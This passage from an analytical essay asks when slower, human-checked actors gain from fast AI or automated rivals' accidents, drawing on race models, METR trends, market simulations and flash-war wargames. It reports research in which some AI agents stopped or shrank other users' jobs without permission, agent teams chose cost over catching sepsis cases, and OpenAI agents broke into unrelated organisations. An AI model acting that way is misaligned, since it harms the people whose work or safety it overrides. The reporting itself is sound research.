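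everyone gains more if all are safe: p > 1 − 1/s

safe teams spread by imitation: p > 1 − 1/(3s)

The thresholds differ because an unsafe team gains most when its opponent is safe. If the prize is 1 and earnings are measured per unit of time, two safe teams share the prize and get 1/2 each. Two unsafe teams finish s times faster but may lose everything, so each expects (1 − p)s/2. An unsafe team facing a safe one expects (1 − p)s, and the safe team gets nothing. Summed over both kinds of opponent, safety earns 1/2 and speed earns 3(1 − p)s/2, which is where the 3 comes from.

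If unsafe teams are 50 percent faster, everyone would be better off with safe development once an unsafe team's risk of losing everything in a setback exceeds 33 percent. But unsafe teams keep spreading until that risk exceeds 78 percent. In long races, however, careful teams took over even at a risk of 60 percent, because steady income along the way mattered more than the final prize.

Han and colleagues found the same thresholds when racers shared the damage from a setback. But who suffers the damage does matter to a careful team that hopes to win by default. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) discusses an earlier race model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which a disaster leaves every firm with nothing, so outlasting a reckless rival is worthless.

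### More than one fast rival

A slower actor that hopes to win through its rivals' accidents needs all of them to fail. Suppose, as an invented example, that each of five fast rivals independently has a 50 percent chance of ruin. All five fail with a probability of 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. For an even chance of outlasting them all, the slower actor would need each to have an 87 percent chance of ruin. If each faces ruin once every ten years on average, that takes about 20 years, compared with seven for a single rival. (If the rivals all use the same flawed software, one fault could ruin them together, and the odds change.)

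The rivals that survive may also become stronger, as Getco did by merging with Knight. A slower actor can wait years for a rival to fail, and another fast firm can then take the failed rival's customers.

In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), the organisational theorist James March gives a more general reason why reliability does little to help an organisation come first. In his model, each organisation's performance is a random draw from a normal distribution, and the best draw wins. Against a single competitor, the organisation with the higher average is more likely to win, regardless of variability. As the number of competitors grows, variability matters more and the average matters less, because beating a hundred others takes an exceptional result, which a consistent organisation rarely has.

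Accidents themselves don't help fast actors win, because they make very bad results more likely, while coming first depends on very good ones. March notes that an improvement that prevents only the worst results makes finishing last less likely without reducing the chance of finishing first. A second technician or an automatic loss limit at Knight would have been close to this kind of improvement. Requiring a person to approve every trade would also have ruled out the best results, and in March's model this can lower the chance of coming first even if it raises average performance.

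The slower actor doesn't always need to come first. With the five rivals above, it would finish in the top three of six half the time, although without accidents it would always be last. In many markets, third place is profitable. Wars often have only one main opponent, so a more reliable army doesn't need several rivals to have accidents.

Staying careful while behind may be difficult, though. March expects competitors with low average performance to gamble when finishing near the top matters a lot, which pushes stronger competitors to gamble too. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some evidence for this, as participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, though they also responded to what their opponent had just done. A human-checked actor that waits for others to fail spends most of the contest behind,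 so it would be under this pressure for years. It could also make a fast actor more reckless after an accident, which would help its slower rival if a second accident followed.

### Rescue, learning and better machines

Investors can turn a ruinous accident into a partial loss, as they did at Knight. Its old shareholders kept about 27 percent of the company. If we count the rest as lost, an accident like this about every 6.5 years would cancel a 20-point growth advantage. But Knight's competitors gained much less than its owners lost, because they still had to compete with a functioning firm.

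Investors rescue a company if they expect its future profits to justify the price, so a firm whose speed is valuable is more likely to find the money. Fast actors outside finance may have no equivalent rescue, as an army, for example, can't replace its aircraft and pilots over a weekend.

A fast actor that learns from its accidents can recover most of its advantage. In the earlier invented example, it grows 20 points faster than the slow actor and loses half its resources every 3.5 years. If it learns enough from each accident to halve its future accident rate, it has the first accident after 3.5 years on average, the second seven years later and the third 14 years after that. It then has three accidents in 24.5 years instead of seven, and ends up about 17 times as large as the slow actor instead of roughly the same size.

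Real organisations don't learn so reliably. Knight drew only a narrow lesson from its 2011 loss, and Patriot crews still repeated the 2003 errors in tests more than a decade later.

Lessons can also go out of date. In one of March's simulations, members of an organisation learned from its shared beliefs, and the organisation learned from its best-informed members. Each fact about the outside world had a 2 percent chance of changing each period. The organisation's knowledge improved at first, but as everyone came to agree, nobody noticed the changes, and its accuracy fell to the level of chance. Replacing a tenth of the members each period prevented this. The simulation covers ordinary learning, not accidents, but it suggests that a company could learn the right lesson from a failure and later apply it to software that has since changed.

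Machines may also become more reliable without any accident to learn from. If an actor's risk of ruin starts at an average of once every 20 years and falls by 10 percent a year, the risks over all future years add up to 0.5. The actor then has a 61 percent chance of never being ruined, whereas a constant risk would make eventual ruin certain. A slower rival's best opportunity would therefore come while the technology was new.

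However, accidents don't become rarer if use of the machines grows faster than their reliability per action. Each accident may also do more damage once an owner trusts the machine with larger accounts or more important systems.

### How long a setback would erase an AI lead

An accident at an AI company usually costs it time, because its models and research still exist afterwards. The company loses its lead if it stops for as long as its closest competitor needs to catch up. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If the competitor keeps to this pace:

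months needed to catch up = 3.6 × log₂(leader's time horizon ÷ competitor's time horizon)

A company whose model has twice its competitor's time horizon would lose its lead if it made no progress for 3.6 months. A lead of 10 percent would disappear in about two weeks. At this pace, time horizons grow tenfold in a year, so even an accident that somehow destroyed 90 percent of a company's capability would set it back only one year.

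These figures depend on the doubling time, which seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, so the 3.6 months could be from about 3.2 to 4. The time horizons were less certain, but an error that changes all of them by the same factor doesn't affect the ratio between two models' horizons.

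Actual leads are short. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best publicly available proprietary models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka used a different index from METR's, but at METR's pace, 93 days corresponds to a time horizon about 1.8 times as long. The real leads may be longer, because companies may reach these scores privately before they release a model.

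A competitor that improves more slowly can keep up only if the leader stops repeatedly. Suppose a company that uses human checks doubles its models' time horizon every five months (an invented figure), while a fast company takes 3.6 months. In a year, the careful company completes 2.4 doublings and the fast one 3.3. Accidents would have to stop all progress at the fast company for about 3.4 months of every year to keep the two level.

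Few setbacks stop all of a developer's work. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but its other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the true delay was slightly longer. Anthropic chose this delay, but an accident that interrupts one training run might set a developer back just as little. OpenAI paused training twice after its incidents and stayed near the front.

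Careful checking can delay a company more than such a pause, because it slows every new model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, modelled how such waits would affect the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are fairly short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. But if one company waited 60 days each time and its rivals didn't, accidents would have to set those rivals back about four months to offset the careful company's delay.

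Rapid progress could also make a lost lead harder to recover. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, so a company with better models can improve its next ones faster. If its competitors speed up less, they will need longer to catch up than the present gap in days suggests.

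Competitors may also slow down when the leader does. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) points out that Chinese models get some of their capability from American ones, for example through distillation (training a model on another's outputs). If a leading American company stopped for three months, a Chinese competitor could keep using its own chips and researchers but would have no newer American model to learn from, so it might close only part of a three-month gap.

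## When do accidents spread to actors who did not cause them?

An accident can spread to actors who depend on the one that failed, who run similar systems, or who mistake the accident for an attack. This is a serious problem for a human-checked actor that hopes to benefit from its rivals' accidents, because its checks cover only its own machines. The accidents most likely to remove several fast rivals at once are also the most likely to hurt the human-checked actor.

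### How the damage travels

Accidents spread most simply through direct exposure to the actor that failed. A bank that has lent to a failed trading firm loses money however carefully it approves its own trades. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while Southwest, which reportedly didn't use CrowdStrike's software, kept flying. Southwest escaped because it used a different supplier, not because humans approved its actions. Some victims of OpenAI's agents in 2026 had even less connection to the failing actor. Australia's Medicare portal, for example, was exposed just by being on the internet.

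Accidents can also spread between actors who have no dealings with each other, if their systems react to the same event in the same way. Before the stock market crash of October 1987, investors had put $60–90 billion of shares under formulas that sold as prices fell (Kohli 2026, *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*). Each sale lowered prices, which triggered more sales. In August 2007, funds that had chosen shares using similar mathematical strategies all had to sell at about the same time. As in the Flash Crash, the programs mostly did what their owners wanted.

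Retaliation is mainly a problem in war. If an army's drone attacks a foreign ship by mistake, the ship's country sees only an attack. It may retaliate against the army's allies too, including any that keep a person in charge of every weapon.

### Why the largest opportunity is also the worst danger

A slower actor that needs all its fast rivals to fail has much better odds if they tend to fail together. In the earlier invented example, five rivals each have a 50 percent chance of ruin. If their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is about 3 percent. Now suppose they all use the same software, and there is a 40 percent chance that a fault in it ruins them all. Each rival's total risk is still 50 percent, but the chance that all five fail rises to about 40 percent.

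The slower firm faces other problems in that 40 percent. Suppose each of the five fast firms serves 18 percent of the customers and the slower firm serves the other 10 percent. If one fast firm fails, the remaining firms can take on its customers by growing about 22 percent each. If all five fail, the slower firm would have to become ten times as large to serve everyone, while lenders are frightened and suppliers have lost most of their income. It may also own the same assets that the failed firms' creditors are selling.

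The slower firm may have the same fault as its rivals, because it probably buys its AI from one of the few companies that supply them. A person who approves each action can stop a bad order but can't restore a model that has stopped working. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that common technologies and providers are already creating deeper connections across the financial system.

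A slower actor therefore benefits from a correlated failure only if it shares little with the firms that fail and can grow while they are in trouble. A mistake confined to one rival, like Knight Capital's, is a smaller but much safer opportunity.

### Brief crashes since 2010

Markets have had many crashes much smaller than the Flash Crash, most of them too short for anyone to react to. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), by the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues, identified 18,520 crashes and spikes in the prices of American shares between 2006 and 2011, or at least a dozen per trading day. In each one, the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8 percent in total, within 1.5 seconds.

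In a paper revised in 2013, Johnson and colleagues found that these crashes became much more common at durations below about 0.65 seconds, and spikes below about 0.95 seconds. They suggest that markets behave differently at speeds too fast for people to take part. At those speeds, many programs compete using only a few simple strategies, so large groups of them often buy or sell together.

The counts are good evidence that such events happen, but weaker evidence for this explanation. In a 2012 paper, Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon attributed most of these small crashes to a type of order that trades through several price levels on one exchange without looking for better prices elsewhere. On their account, one impatient trader can cause a crash without any herd of programs. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr compared several years of American data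 and found that liquidity, or how easily traders can buy or sell without moving the price, was the dominant factor. They also found similar patterns across years, so the problem does not seem limited to one period.

Whether fast traders absorb or spread these shocks seems to depend on how many stocks are affected. In a 2018 paper, Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues studied extreme ten-second price moves on Nasdaq. When one stock moved sharply, high-frequency traders on average took the other side of the trade, which steadied the price. When several stocks moved at once, their trading on balance added to the pressure. The study found little evidence that high-frequency traders caused the moves.

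A half-second crash in one share can harm only those slow investors who have an order waiting at that moment, and few do. Larger crashes affect more people. In October 2016 the pound fell about 9 percent against the dollar within minutes, during the quiet early hours of Asian trading, and then recovered most of the loss. Even then, a British company that didn't need to exchange currency that morning could ignore the fall.

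### The Bank of England's warnings about AI traders

Regulators now worry that AI agents could create larger and longer shocks. In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, discussed "deep trading agents", partly autonomous trading systems that their users may not fully understand. Hall warned that these agents could amplify shocks or collude in ways that are hard to detect, according to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* Commons' *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* reports that in October 2025 he told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets for the time being, though herding could become one.

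By 2026 the warnings were more urgent. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June speech *Agents of change* (2026) that agents responding alike to the same triggers could make prices swing more violently in a crisis. She also thought authorities should treat simultaneous disruption at several firms, from a cyberattack or a faulty repair, as more likely than before. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, on simulations to find which features of an agent's design cause herding. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November Hall again warned of collusion, larger price swings and threats to the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

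Breeden doubts that a person can realistically approve every action an AI agent takes. She asks whether markets need safeguards that stop trading everywhere if faulty AI causes a collapse. Such a halt would protect both slow and fast actors, which a single firm's approval rule can't do.

This is still mostly a concern about the future. The Bank of England (2026) told parliament in April that financial firms did not seem to have adopted the more advanced forms of AI yet. A Cambridge survey cited by Euronext found that 52 percent of finance firms were using AI agents, but Breeden noted that trading firms mostly gave autonomous AI lower-risk jobs such as research. Human traders interviewed in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) expected the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to keep them employed for a while. They have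 an obvious reason to hope so, but their view is consistent with what the Bank has seen. Because adoption is still limited, nobody has yet observed how a market full of AI agents behaves in a crisis.

### A model of AI-managed savings

Kohli tries to estimate what might happen if AI agents managed the savings of millions of people. In the simulation, each client's agent forms an opinion about 20 American shares, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk and trades. Kohli builds the underlying share prices from real daily returns between 1990 and 2022. The agents' trades then move those prices, and the agents react to the new prices the next day.

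Two automatic rules cause most of the damage. Half of the agents sell shares when prices become more volatile, and three in ten halve a client's holdings after that client has lost more than 15 percent. Each rule is a sensible way to protect one client, but when millions of agents follow it, they sell at the same time and push prices down further.

In the basic version of the model, agents manage 5 percent of the stock market. Kohli measures how far their own trading pushes the market down in five days. The fall exceeds 1.41 percent only 1 percent of the time. A fall of that size would take about $14,000 off a $1 million portfolio that follows the market. The threshold is 0.62 percent when agents manage 1 percent of the market, and 2.16 percent when they manage 15 percent. It grows more slowly than the agents' share because, in the model, an order's effect on prices rises roughly with the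 square root of its size.

Kohli also simulates a slower adviser that has the same opinions but reviews each client only once every 21 trading days, spreading the reviews across different days. The always-on agents cause between 1.47 and 1.90 times as much of this extreme selling as the slower adviser. The estimates are rough (the ratio at a 5 percent share is 1.82, give or take 0.79), but they suggest that reacting more slowly, and at different times, makes the whole market safer. Because the slower adviser's clients own the same shares as everyone else, they share this benefit with the rest of the market, and their savings also fall if a rival's agents sell heavily.

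Surprisingly, spreading clients over more AI model providers does not reduce market-wide selling in Kohli's simulation. Kohli assumes that one provider serves 80.5 percent of clients, which was the largest chatbot's share of worldwide use in September 2026. The agents' opinions are then so alike that millions of them behave like about two independent investors. But differences of opinion mostly move money from one share to another, while the automatic rules make agents sell everything.

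This partly contradicts *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), a theoretical study which argues that a shared model creates a risk that adding more agents cannot reduce. The two studies agree more closely about errors in the model itself. When Kohli feeds false bad news to the provider with 80 percent of clients, the market falls by as much as 1.05 percent, compared with 0.19 percent when the same news goes to one of ten equal providers. Having many providers therefore protects a market against one provider's mistake, but not against rules that all the agents follow.

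The largest effect comes from replaying past crises. Kohli estimates that if agents had managed 10 percent of the market in 2020, the pandemic crash, a fall of almost 40 percent, would have been about 8.6 percentage points deeper. In the replay of the slower 2008 crisis, the agents sold early and bought back before the bottom, and the total fall was about 1.5 percentage points smaller. Fast crashes are the main danger, which is a problem for investors who need time to decide.

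These numbers depend heavily on the two selling rules. Kohli borrows the rules from existing investment strategies, but assumes how many AI-advised clients would use them and how much of the market the agents hold. The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size. Using different rules for different clients, spreading trades over several days and adding a brake on the agents' combined trading reduced the extreme selling by 63 percent, with no measurable cost to clients.

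### Good agents in bad groups

Testing each agent separately may not reveal how agents will behave as a group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same software task to a single AI agent and to a team of nine, with one manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. The task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and limiting costs.

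Teams chose money more often than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, which meant missing about 16 more of the 28 patients with sepsis on average. The gap was about 35 points for two slightly older models and 5 points or less for two others. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, so a small gap on one task did not guarantee a small gap on the other.

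Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix the harm they found. Differences in testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84 percent of the gap. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change anyone's work, and have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

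Checking each agent's work separately would not have found a fault in any of them. But all nine agents worked for one owner, and no patient was harmed because this was an experiment. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied the more relevant case, in which each agent serves a different person and all the agents share a scarce resource.

In one of the four settings, agents ran jobs for 4 to 16 researchers who shared a computing budget too small for all the jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64 percent of the best possible result. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30 percent when they could message each other and 7 percent when they couldn't. Some models' agents also stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission, between 4 and 7 times per trial for the GPT and Qwen models tested. Opus 5 agents never did this. These takeovers usually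 went with a better result for the group, but a researcher whose job was stopped would still lose out.

Speed itself also caused harm when personal assistants arranged a shared food order or trip. One user had a request, such as eating early because of a medicine. In at least 94 percent of completed trials, the request was sent to the agent that placed the order, but the agent received it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent. The rest of the time, it acted while the message was still waiting.

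Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed trials. With Opus 5 agents, a rerun alone saved the request 45.5 percent of the time, and blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73.1 percent. The block worked because it applied to the agent about to act, whoever owned it. A user who checks every message before sending it gains nothing if someone else's agent places the order first.

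### Flash war

Scharre calls the military version of this problem a "flash war". Two countries put autonomous weapons near each other, and neither knows how the other's will react. One machine makes a threatening move, the other responds, and the exchange escalates faster than commanders can understand or stop it. As in a flash crash, each machine might be following its instructions.

Two simple rules can escalate quickly when each responds to the other. In a harmless example from 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed two Amazon sellers asking absurd prices for a textbook about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round raised the price by about 27%, so with one round a day it doubled roughly every three days, reaching $23.7 million before anyone intervened. Either rule would have been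 safe against a competitor with a fixed price.

Missiles would leave less time to notice. A country that requires human approval could still help stop a flash war by declining to return fire. But it can't prevent the first exchange between two other countries' machines, and if its forces come under attack, waiting may cost lives. Its restraint also works only if the other side can recognise it.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame in which players represented the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea in a future crisis, with AI and autonomous weapons on both sides. Players could change how much freedom their machines had, and did so to show resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation.

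To show resolve, a government may give its weapons more freedom to act, and it has the strongest reason to do this during a crisis, when a mistake would be most dangerous. Wong and colleagues also expected machines to be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially signals that the opponent wants to de-escalate.

The game can't show how likely a flash war is, because it was an exploratory exercise with imagined weapons, and players who risk nothing may escalate more readily than real leaders. No flash war has happened, but that is only mildly reassuring, because few countries have yet deployed large numbers of autonomous weapons opposite each other.

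### A race that one accident can end

Some researchers fear that an accident with a very powerful AI could ruin everyone, including developers who had been careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between several teams to build the first such AI, where a disaster leaves every team with nothing. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of disaster.

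Teams also differ in how much they mind losing. The model calls this enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team is equally happy if a rival builds the AI safely. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each does best by choosing:

safety = range of skill ÷ (number of teams × enmity)

with a maximum of 1. If skill can be anything from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams it is 80 percent. But if two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, both choose full safety. A large range of skill also helps, because cutting corners is then less likely to change who wins. More surprisingly, the danger rises when teams know more about their own and each other's skill.

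The model is very simple, and real developers can't choose a precise level of safety. Its value here is to show how much depends on who suffers the accident. Suppose a careful team is certain to finish second, behind a fast team whose AI has a probability *r* of disaster. Count a win for the careful team as 1, a disaster that ruins it as 0, and a safe win by its rival as 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The careful team can then expect:

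if the accident ruins everyone: (1 − r)(1 − e)

if it ruins only the fast team, and the careful team then wins: (1 − r)(1 − e) + r

With an enmity of 0.5, raising the fast team's risk from 10 to 50 percent lowers the careful team's expected payoff from 0.45 to 0.25 if disasters are shared, and raises it from 0.55 to 0.75 if accidents are private. A careful team that expects shared disasters should therefore want to make its rivals safer, even at some disadvantage to itself, for example by giving them its safety research. A team that expects private accidents has a selfish reason to keep that research secret.

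The AI accidents of 2025 and 2026 were somewhere in between. PocketOS mainly hurt itself and its customers, while OpenAI's agents broke into organisations that had nothing to do with the race. None came close to ruining everyone. It is disputed whether future accidents could, but a developer can't assume that damage will stay as contained as it was when the systems were weaker.

### When a slower actor is safe from the damage

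A slower actor is best protected when it needs nothing from its rivals, or from the market they trade in, during the accident. An investor with no debts can wait for prices to recover, as many did on the afternoon of the Flash Crash. In Kohli's model, half of the agents' effect on prices would disappear in about 27 trading days if they stopped trading after a panic and markets were no more volatile than before. Someone saving for retirement can wait that long, but a fund that has borrowed to buy shares may have to sell within days, however carefully its staff approve each trade.

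Independence also requires separate equipment, which is expensive. Breeden asks whether important financial firms should keep completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their main ones quickly from scratch. She also mentions Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme as a model for letting one bank provide another's basic services during a disruption. A slower bank that still worked when its rivals didn't could serve their customers, and might keep some of them afterwards. But having a person approve every action wouldn't keep the slower bank running if all the banks relied on the same cloud provider and that provider failed.

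Distance also protects an actor, but it can remove the opportunity to benefit. A country far from a flash war may avoid the fighting but is unlikely to gain territory from it. The airlines that gained most after a rival's crash were those that flew the same routes. A slower actor therefore does best when it serves the same customers as its rivals but shares little of their software, suppliers or debt. Few companies that buy AI from a handful of developers meet both conditions.
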